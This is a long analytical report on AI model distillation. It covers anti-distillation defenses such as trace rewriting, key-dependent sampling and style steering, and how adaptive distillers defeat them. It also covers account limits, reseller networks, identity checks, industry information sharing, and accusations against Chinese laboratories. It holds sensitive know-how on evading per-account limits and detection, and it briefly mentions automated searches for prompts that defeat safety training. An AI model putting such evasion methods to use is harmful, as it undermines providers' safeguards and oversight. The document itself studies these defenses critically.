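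In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite an unmodified teacher's reasoning traces while keeping the final answers. They used a language model to search for the rewriting instruction that most harmed a set of proxy students. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, up to 61.3 percent lower than students trained on the originals, and more capable students had larger drops.

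The teacher's accuracy rose by about 22 percent on MATH because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. The rewriter had about 120 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion. A frontier developer couldn't count on the same gain, since the developer of the strongest model has nothing much stronger to use as a rewriter. A weaker rewriter might add errors.

Both teams measured the harm to users mainly by whether the final answer was right. The developers who complained when Google hid Gemini's reasoning traces had been reading them to catch the model's misunderstandings. Traces deliberately made hard to follow would serve them badly even if every final answer were correct.

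### Answers that repeat across accounts

Diao and colleagues' method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, keeps the model's usual probabilities for each individual answer. When a model picks a token, its software draws a random number, and normally every request gets fresh ones. In this method, the numbers depend on a secret key, the topic of the request, and how many times the account has already asked about that topic. Someone who asks three questions on one topic still gets three independent answers. But if fifty accounts each ask a similar question as their first on that topic, all fifty draw the same random numbers and tend to get much the same answer. A distiller who spreads requests over many accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates.

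In the simplest case, $K$ accounts making $T$ requests each collect only $T$ independent answers instead of $KT$. The bound on the student's learning gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ independent answers, so it is $\sqrt{K}$ times larger, or about seven times for 50 accounts. When the requests differ, the distiller gets roughly $NT$ independent answers, where $N$ is the number of topic groups its questions fall into. The defense works well only if $N$ is much smaller than $K$.

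Diao and colleagues tested this with a 397-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher. The table gives the students' scores in percent.

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Defended answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61 |
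| MATH, DeepSeek Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81 |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56 |

The students kept most of what they would have learned, even though the setup favored the defense by having the distiller ask each question in ten different wordings. A distiller with a wide range of questions would lose less. However, an ordinary customer with one account loses nothing, an advantage none of the other methods has. The only honest users affected would be those with a reason to use many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations. They would see less variety in the answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them a separate route to the model.

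### Altered style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method changes the teacher's style while it is writing. They record the model's activations on plain answers and on answers in a chosen style, average each set and take the difference. During generation they add a scaled copy of that difference to the activations:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\lVert x \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation at one token, $\hat{v}$ is the difference scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. The four styles are a rambling scratchpad, a digression into an irrelevant problem, a false start that the model then corrects, and dense jargon. The software switches styles between requests so that a distiller can't find a single pattern to filter out. The method needs no proxy or retraining and adds very little running time.

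The altered answers go only to users whom the provider has flagged as distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the provider has a detector and do not study its accuracy.

Providers say little about their own use of such methods. According to Libon and colleagues, a source-code leak in March 2026 showed that the API behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions without telling the user. This was presumably meant to give distillers who recorded those sessions training data about tools that don't exist.

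### Tests against less obliging distillers

Most of these results assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the answer as given. Ma and colleagues also tested two more active distillers, one who paraphrased the traces before training on them and one who gave extra weight to the most informative steps. Both did worse than the passive one. But the paraphrasing tool dated from 2021 and damaged the structure of the reasoning, so a distiller with a better tool might avoid that problem.

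*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defenses under the same conditions, using a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-weight Qwen student and 10,000 prompts. The defenses included paraphrasing the teacher's answers, replacing 5 to 30 percent of them with plausible wrong ones, cutting them short and removing the reasoning. Each was tested on mathematics, programming and conversation. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent, the only large effect in the 27 comparisons. With the most aggressive paraphrasing, the mathematics score was 69.4 percent. With 30 percent of the answers wrong, the student's programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 percent, and only its conversation got noticeably worse.

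These results probably make the defenses look weaker than they are. Jiang chose a student that was already capable, and Zhang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.2 percent on 500 competition problems before any distillation. If Jiang's student learned little mathematics from the undefended teacher, no defense could have reduced its gains much. In any case, wrong answers in 30 percent of replies would drive away customers long before they hindered a distiller.

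Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little without a description of the distiller's strength. They describe a distiller by its query budget $Q$ (the number of requests it can make), its data budget $D$ (the number of different questions it has), and its interface profile (what the API lets it send and see). The original evaluation of antidistillation sampling corresponds to a distiller with $Q = D = 5{,}231$ and an API that returns only text.

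They then changed these conditions, using only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of GSM8K. Simply cleaning up the collected text, with no extra requests, raised the student above its undistilled score at every one of these settings. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings. With enough requests and an optional API feature that gives customers more control over the answer, it recovered almost completely at all five. Providers can remove that feature, as Anthropic has in recent Claude models.

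Providers can't easily block the extra requests, because the more they spoil their answers, the more retries honest customers need. If the altered teacher solves a problem on only half of its attempts, an honest customer who needs the right answer will ask twice on average. If it succeeds on one attempt in five, the customer will ask five times on average. Libon and colleagues set the distiller's query budget at $D$ times the average number of attempts an honest user would need. At the stronger settings, a distiller with that budget recovered nearly everything it had lost to the defense.

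*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between provider and distiller as a game. The provider does best by multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{-\lambda v}$ and rescaling, where $v$ is how much the answer helps the student that trains on it. Antidistillation sampling approximates this strategy. The distiller does best by weighting the answers it has collected by $e^{\eta v}$, where $\eta$ sets how selective it is. Earlier evaluations left out the distiller's weighting. The table shows what happened on GSM8K when the paper included it, again in percent. Product of Experts is the paper's own defense, which needs less compute.

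| Defense | Teacher | Student, passive | Student, selective | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 percent, which means about 40 percent more wrong answers for the customer. It lowered a passive student's accuracy by 23 points, but a selective student's by only about 5. Allouah and colleagues regard the selective student's score as a lower bound on what a determined distiller could recover, because that student made no further requests and rewrote nothing.

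Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning (RL) after distillation. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on the resulting answers. Right after distillation, students performed worse the more the sampling had degraded the teacher's answers. After RL, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean answers, and they beat a student trained with RL alone. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher's answers had become so poor that a student could learn little from them.

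These three outside tests all covered antidistillation sampling, using small models and mathematics problems. Trace rewriting has had less scrutiny, though Allouah and colleagues found that it can badly reduce the quality of the reasoning. The performance of students trained on rewritten traces fell much further than that of students in the RL experiment, and they might not recover as easily.

### The dilemma

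These defenses may be failing because honest readers and student models both use the steps in an answer, and a provider can't tell from a single request which of the two will use the reply. Leaving steps out of a proof would hurt honest readers too. Disguising the steps may not help either, because a distiller can have another model restate the answer plainly. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from a similar argument that defenses applied to one response at a time probably can't prevent distillation.

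Allouah and colleagues' cheaper defense gives a compact example. They count an answer as valuable to a distiller when the teacher rates it much more probable than a proxy student does. The provider's best move is then to mix the two models:

$$p_{\text{released}}(y) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(y)^{1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{proxy}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the right next step a probability of 0.8 and a tempting mistake 0.2, while the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the value used in the GSM8K test, the released model takes the right step only 40 percent of the time. The released model gets worse wherever the teacher was better than a small model, which is where customers had a reason to pay for the teacher.

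Altering answers can sometimes harm a student model without harming customers, because people and training runs use text differently. A bare correct answer can be all a customer wants and still make a student worse, as happened when Zhang and colleagues trained a student on R1's answers without the working. A distiller has to repair such material before using it. This is easy in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results. No automatic test shows whether a provider has made a legal opinion or market analysis subtly misleading, so altered answers of that kind are probably more likely to do lasting harm to a student, but they are also more likely to mislead a customer.

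### Raising the cost of copying

A defense that doesn't stop distillers could still be worthwhile if it made copying expensive enough, but the added expense looks small. If altered answers force a distiller to make twice as many requests, the campaign of 28.8 million exchanges priced earlier would cost $4.4 million instead of $2.2 million. The provider's costs would rise too, since antidistillation sampling nearly tripled the time the teacher took to answer on GSM8K and almost quadrupled it on MATH. A frontier developer's costs would rise by a smaller proportion, because its teacher would be far larger than the proxy, but if it altered all its answers, the increase would apply to every customer's requests.

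Time and the risk of detection may matter more than the fees. Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that a distiller who doesn't notice the alteration finds out only after spending money and weeks training a student on the data. Under Diao and colleagues' method, new accounts add little, so the distiller has to send more requests from each one, which takes longer or makes the account easier to spot. These delays and risks could help prevent transfer in the weak sense of making rivals arrive too late, even though the API fees are trivial.

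### Spoiling answers only for suspects

The dilemma assumes that the provider can't tell distillers from honest customers. If it can, it may give honest customers the normal model and send altered answers only to suspected distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their advisory and say the changes should be subtle. Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer it to refusals and bans, which alert distillers, who can then open new accounts.

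The method then depends on the detector. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 950 distillers and 4,995 honest customers, so about five of every six accounts that receive altered answers will be innocent. These figures are invented, but any detector has this problem when distillers are rare. The mistakes won't be random either. Ngo and Chattopadhyay mention a burst of requests or an unusual mix of questions as possible signs of distillation, and a university group running a benchmark would show both.

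A banned customer can complain, but one who receives secretly altered answers may go on relying on them. Changes to style waste the customer's time with digressions and jargon, while changes to content might lead a small firm to ship faulty code and never learn why the model had become worse. The secrecy that makes the method effective against distillers also keeps wrongly suspected customers from appealing. A provider could limit the harm by altering only the style, or by requiring much stronger evidence before it makes answers less accurate.

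It is also hard to choose how strongly to alter the answers. A provider could alter them very strongly if only suspected distillers saw the results, and in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, only very strong alteration had effects that lasted through RL. But answers altered that much are so obviously bad that a distiller would notice and discard them. RL undid the effects of the milder changes that might go unnoticed. This problem should be smallest for work that neither a distiller nor an RL grader can check automatically.

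### Judging requests in batches

One request for a proof is not evidence of distillation, so a provider needs to look for patterns, such as 50,000 requests for graded, step-by-step proofs in the same format. Javaheri and colleagues therefore distinguish response-level defenses, which act on each reply separately, from batch-level defenses, which look at many related requests together. They expect batch-level defenses to work better, except when a response-level defense blocks a single dangerous subject, such as hacking, and most customers lose little.

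Batch-level defenses, which look at the whole pattern of requests, also cover uses that altering the text hardly affects. When a distiller uses the teacher as a grader, changing the style of its replies leaves the verdicts intact, and changing the verdicts would give wrong grades to honest customers who have the model grade work. Batch-level defenses could still detect the grading, as well as automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training, because both take a great many requests.

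It is hard to work out which requests belong together while they are still coming in. Javaheri and colleagues infer from public reports that providers have so far recognized distillation campaigns mostly in hindsight, and that distillers make the campaigns harder to recognize by using many accounts in different places.

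## Account limits, country bans and how they are evaded

To judge requests in batches, a provider needs some idea of who sends them. The third premise, that developers can give access only to people who will not train on the answers, requires more than that.

### Countries and owners

OpenAI serves more than 160 countries but has never served mainland China or Hong Kong. Before mid-2024, this restriction stopped few determined users. Chen, reporting from Shanghai, described users who reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, and developers who sent API requests through servers abroad. OpenAI then announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from July 9. These included China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).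 Alibaba and Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, promptly invited affected developers to switch to Alibaba's and Zhipu's models, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

Blocking traffic from China does not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to businesses controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such businesses to share data with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for distillation. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms the rule could affect.

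An ownership rule works only if the provider knows who owns its customers. Anthropic says that MiniMax, one of the laboratories it accuses, resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent.

### What a limit on each account can catch

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can send in a minute or a day. It is the simplest guard against a user who wants millions of answers, but a distiller can spread those requests over many accounts.

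Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. They ran from April 22 to June 5, which is 45 days, so the average account sent

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{45 \times 25{,}000} \approx 26$$

exchanges a day. Anyone who uses a chatbot at work might send that many. At the 3,000 output tokens and $25 price assumed earlier, each account would run up a bill of about $2 a day. The same sum for the other campaigns in Anthropic's September report gives very different results.

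| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 45 | 25,000 | 26 |
| Z.AI, cleaning of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 1 | 3,500 | 860 |

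These averages assume that every account was active throughout. If the 25,000 accounts each lasted only nine days before Anthropic banned them, they averaged 128 exchanges per account per day.

An account with 860 exchanges a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that much, but a coding agent can send a request after every step, and a business with a product built on Claude may send far more. So 860 a day is unusual for a personal subscription but not for a large company's account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to compare each account's usage with its type of subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage.

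The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 640,000 a day. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, the distiller would have needed only 6,400 accounts to sustain that average, and it had almost four times as many. A cap of 20 would have required 32,000 accounts, about 7,000 more than it had, but would also have stopped many legitimate programmers partway through the workday. On the peak day, however, a cap of 100 would have required 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Per-account limits therefore mainly hinder distillers who are in a hurry or short of accounts.

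### Resellers and other ways in

Distillers can get accounts in bulk from proxy resellers, known in China as transfer stations. A reseller controls a large pool of accounts, many of them opened with false identities or stolen cards, and passes its customers' requests through them, which hides who sent what. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing also saves the distiller money, because hiding each training request among nine ordinary ones would otherwise mean buying all ten.

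Access to Claude is resold fairly openly in China. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell it (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Some of the payments are in cryptocurrency, according to *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments. Nobody seems to have a firm count of the resellers' servers. Markovic (2026) gives 80,000 in its headline, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but "over 10,800" in its summary.

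Country bans create much of the demand for resold access. A student in Shanghai who can't buy Claude from Anthropic may buy it from a reseller, and the student's homework questions help hide a laboratory's requests sent through the same reseller. Lifting the bans would remove some of this cover, but it would also let laboratories hide among millions of direct Chinese customers without paying a middleman. It isn't clear whether keeping or lifting the bans would help distillers more.

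Cloud platforms and model routers (services that pass requests on to many developers' models) also give access to models, but the developer then has to rely partly on another company's checks. The three agencies say that some routers automatically obscure information about the user. They also describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share and use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators switched in a similar way. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, some of whose accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

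### Buying other people's conversations

A distiller can also obtain a model's outputs without any accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that people used to reach the model. Some resellers also save and sell their customers' exchanges.

Rate limits and country bans don't stop someone from buying other people's conversations with a model. The ordinary users whose conversations were sold also gave detectors little to find. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop and the use of purchased conversations much harder.

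Buyers of logs can't choose the questions, and they usually get at most a summary of the reasoning. But the logs contain real coding sessions, which are the long tasks that distillers want.

Some laboratories allegedly took their questions from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers the answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This may explain why Moonshot's accounts averaged only six exchanges a day. In the same report, Anthropic says that Xiaomi replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude, mostly as a free trial of Xiaomi's own model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect those sessions.

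Anthropic draws a similar inference about MiniMax's reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but a reseller run for profit might also offer only models its customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

### Looking across accounts

Examining requests from many accounts together can catch distillation that per-account limits miss. In its February post, Anthropic described a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it. Anthropic also noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and it traced some of them to particular researchers. It now tries to connect a network of accounts to an organization before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

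This kind of detection works best against large campaigns, since every extra account adds to the pattern. Small campaigns are harder to detect, and a hundred accounts sending 25 requests a day would still collect 10,000 exchanges in four days. If each exchange were a complete transcript, that would reach the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack.

Detection alone also doesn't end a distillation campaign. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

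The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 may mean the controls have begun to slow distillers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is behind too, but it attributes the delays to chip rules as well as American safeguards, so the effect of the safeguards alone is unclear. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published earlier that month, reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training. Distillers may well be putting in more effort and gaining less from it.

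### Identity checks and honest users

The best argument for identity checks is that they make accounts expensive. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 and is banned after five days at 26 exchanges a day. Each account then yields 130 exchanges, so a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges needs about 220,000 accounts. They would cost $1.1 million, half the $2.2 million API bill estimated earlier. If identity checks raised the price to $100 per account, the total would be $22 million. Both prices are invented, but they illustrate why identity checks work better with quick bans. Without bans, the distiller could keep using the same 25,000 accounts, which would cost only $2.5 million even at $100 each.

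Sign-up checks don't stop a distiller who uses a stolen API key, because the key's owner has already passed them. They also don't stop a distiller who buys logs of the model's outputs.

Anthropic doesn't ask most customers for identification. It strengthened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the programs that fraudsters exploited most, and it can require a check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Anyone who fails the check loses access. The burden falls mainly on people with some connection to the banned countries, including those who don't want their conversations linked to a passport because they fear their own government.

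Country rules can also catch developers trying to obey them. The Decoder described one who received a warning from OpenAI in 2024 about traffic from unsupported regions. The developer had several API keys and couldn't tell which one was responsible. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said about 5 percent of the traffic came from China or Hong Kong, apparently through a single app. The June 2026 export restrictions on Mythos and Fable led Anthropic to switch the models off for customers worldwide.

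Detection also intrudes on privacy. Anthropic's September report describes an engineer who exposed passwords in use at several large Chinese companies, and others building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. All of them thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic fairly cites these cases against the laboratories that passed the requests on, but the cases also show how much its investigators can learn about people who never knowingly used its service. A provider can't easily distinguish a distiller from an ordinary customer without examining what both send.

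### Sharing between rivals

A distiller can divide its work among providers so that none of them sees all of it. According to Anthropic, when Z.AI wanted training data on hacking, it had another American company's model solve the problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. The three agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and routers.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony to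 support a bill that the article's authors helped develop.

Antitrust law discourages competitors from exchanging information because they can use it to coordinate prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the agencies made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. Data on how much each customer uses a model could easily do both. Companies still hesitated to share information, and Congress passed an explicit exemption for cybersecurity in 2015. According to Just Security, that exemption doesn't cover distillation.

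Rivals could share some evidence without revealing much about their customers. CNAS has suggested sharing hashed prompts, among other things. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can find out that they received the same prompt without showing each other its wording. With an ordinary hash, changing one word changes the whole code, so this would catch only distillers who reuse text exactly. Anthropic says that Alibaba, for example, inserted one fixed instruction into every request, which companies could hash separately.

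The bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information about distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when the distillation seriously threatens national security. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks. The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of a model if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Just Security argues that delays may be necessary because a laboratory shut out of one company's best model could distil a competitor's comparable model.

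Such agreements are much harder to defend, because companies that jointly hold back products look like a cartel. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions to agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed a bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging". Both criticisms concern joint slowdowns. A bill limited to information about fraudulent accounts would avoid most of this criticism and still help with the problem that Meserole described.

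Even sharing ban lists would require some protection for customers. If one provider wrongly bans a university group for running a large benchmark, the group can move to another, but if providers share their lists, one mistake could lock it out of every leading model. The lists would also have gaps, because SpaceX's AI division and the smaller developers don't belong to the Forum. The three agencies count SpaceX's Grok among the models that Chinese companies have already distilled.

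## The accusations against Chinese developers

Most of what outsiders know about distillation campaigns comes from the companies whose models the distillers used. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each see only the traffic to their own models, and in 2026 all three published accounts of what they had found. Three American security agencies then issued an advisory, and Reuters looked for evidence in documents by Chinese researchers and companies. These sources leave little doubt that Chinese developers have trained models on American models' answers at scale. They contain far less evidence of how much any particular Chinese model gained.

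### Three disclosures in February

In a February 12 letter to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on abilities that OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed. The evidence was an internal review of activity on OpenAI's platform, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter (Taipei Times, 2026). The review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. OpenAI and Microsoft had begun investigating DeepSeek shortly after it released R1 in January 2025. Whether R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models is a separate dispute.

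Besides DeepSeek, the letter reported similar behavior by "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories, as quoted in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the same committee from the America First Policy Institute. The letter also described distillers who used OpenAI's models to filter data and imitate human feedback, and traced some activity to Russia.

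Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a rise in attempts to copy Gemini by questioning it. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The wide variety of tasks suggested to Google that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning traces.

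Google attributes these attempts to private companies and researchers "all over the world" and names none of them. Two witnesses in Congress nonetheless cited its report against Chinese firms. Mahmood told the House committee that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, and Toner told a Senate committee that Chinese firms had carried out the attacks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Google may have told officials more than it published, but its published account supports neither statement.

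In a February 23 post, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total.

To identify the laboratories, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects. Any company running a chatbot in China might want such answers, so the prompts are weaker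 evidence than the links to particular researchers.

Many readers had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that commentators quickly brought up the company's own record. Five months earlier, it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement is a fair reason to question Anthropic's right to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the three laboratories did what Anthropic said.

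The White House took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the campaigns let these actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But Kratsios also said that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

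### Counts that overlap

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the largest campaign against the model that Anthropic knew of. Freifeld reported that Anthropic also wrote that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil that model.

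By its September 10 report, Anthropic had accused seven laboratories. The table combines the counts from all three disclosures. Every count is a minimum, and the daily averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not given | |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not given | |
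| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not given | |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

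The other two laboratories in the September report, SenseTime and a returning MiniMax, have no counts.

Adding Alibaba's two figures to get 180 million would count some traffic twice, because the two periods share the 36 days from May 1 to June 5. If the first campaign ran at a steady rate, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges took place in those 36 days and are presumably included in the 151 million. The total from late April to the end of July would then be about 157 million. On the same assumption, Alibaba averaged about 2.3 million exchanges a day after June 5, which is consistent with the daily peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

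The roughly 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed in ten days are probably included in its 23 million, and the 770,609 exchanges in which Z.AI cleaned reasoning traces are probably included in its 3.4 million.

The periods also differ in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. DeepSeek's campaign may have lasted only those two weeks, or Anthropic may have measured two weeks of a much longer one. The increase from the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February disclosure could reflect better detection as well as heavier use.

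*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report page from the American technology think tank SCSP, leads with a total of 44.8 million exchanges. This is the sum of the February and June figures, which don't appear to overlap, but it leaves out the September counts, which are several times larger. SCSP warns that the numbers are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

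### Answers that went to customers

Some of the exchanges in these totals may not have been training examples. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek allegedly picked out people who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and sent selected requests to Claude Opus. One of those customers was handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defense ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database. A Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a particular individual.

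A relayed exchange could be an answer for a customer, a training example or both, and the published totals don't separate them.

The relaying also makes the Chinese models harder to judge. Customers who received Claude's answers under the Kimi name would have credited Moonshot's model with Claude's abilities, even if Moonshot had transferred none of them. Anyone measuring what Kimi learned has to run the weights themselves, or at least be sure which model is answering.

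### The joint advisory

On September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic can't see what anyone asks GPT or Gemini, so the agencies must have had sources besides Anthropic, presumably including the other American developers.

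The advisory says the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this refers to awareness, not direction.

The advisory makes much stronger claims about what the campaigns achieved. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. This infers the importance of distillation from the effort put into it, but a company may run a large campaign that improves its model only a little, particularly if the answers are cheap. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the day the advisory came out, saying that the Chinese distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This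 would follow only if the companies did nothing but imitate, but they also run reinforcement learning and do their own research.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. API fees would hardly change the figure. At the 3,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens assumed earlier, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $11,000, and ten billion tokens would have cost $250,000. The objection is stronger if the agencies mean the cost of research that American companies paid for and DeepSeek didn't. DeepSeek had said that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

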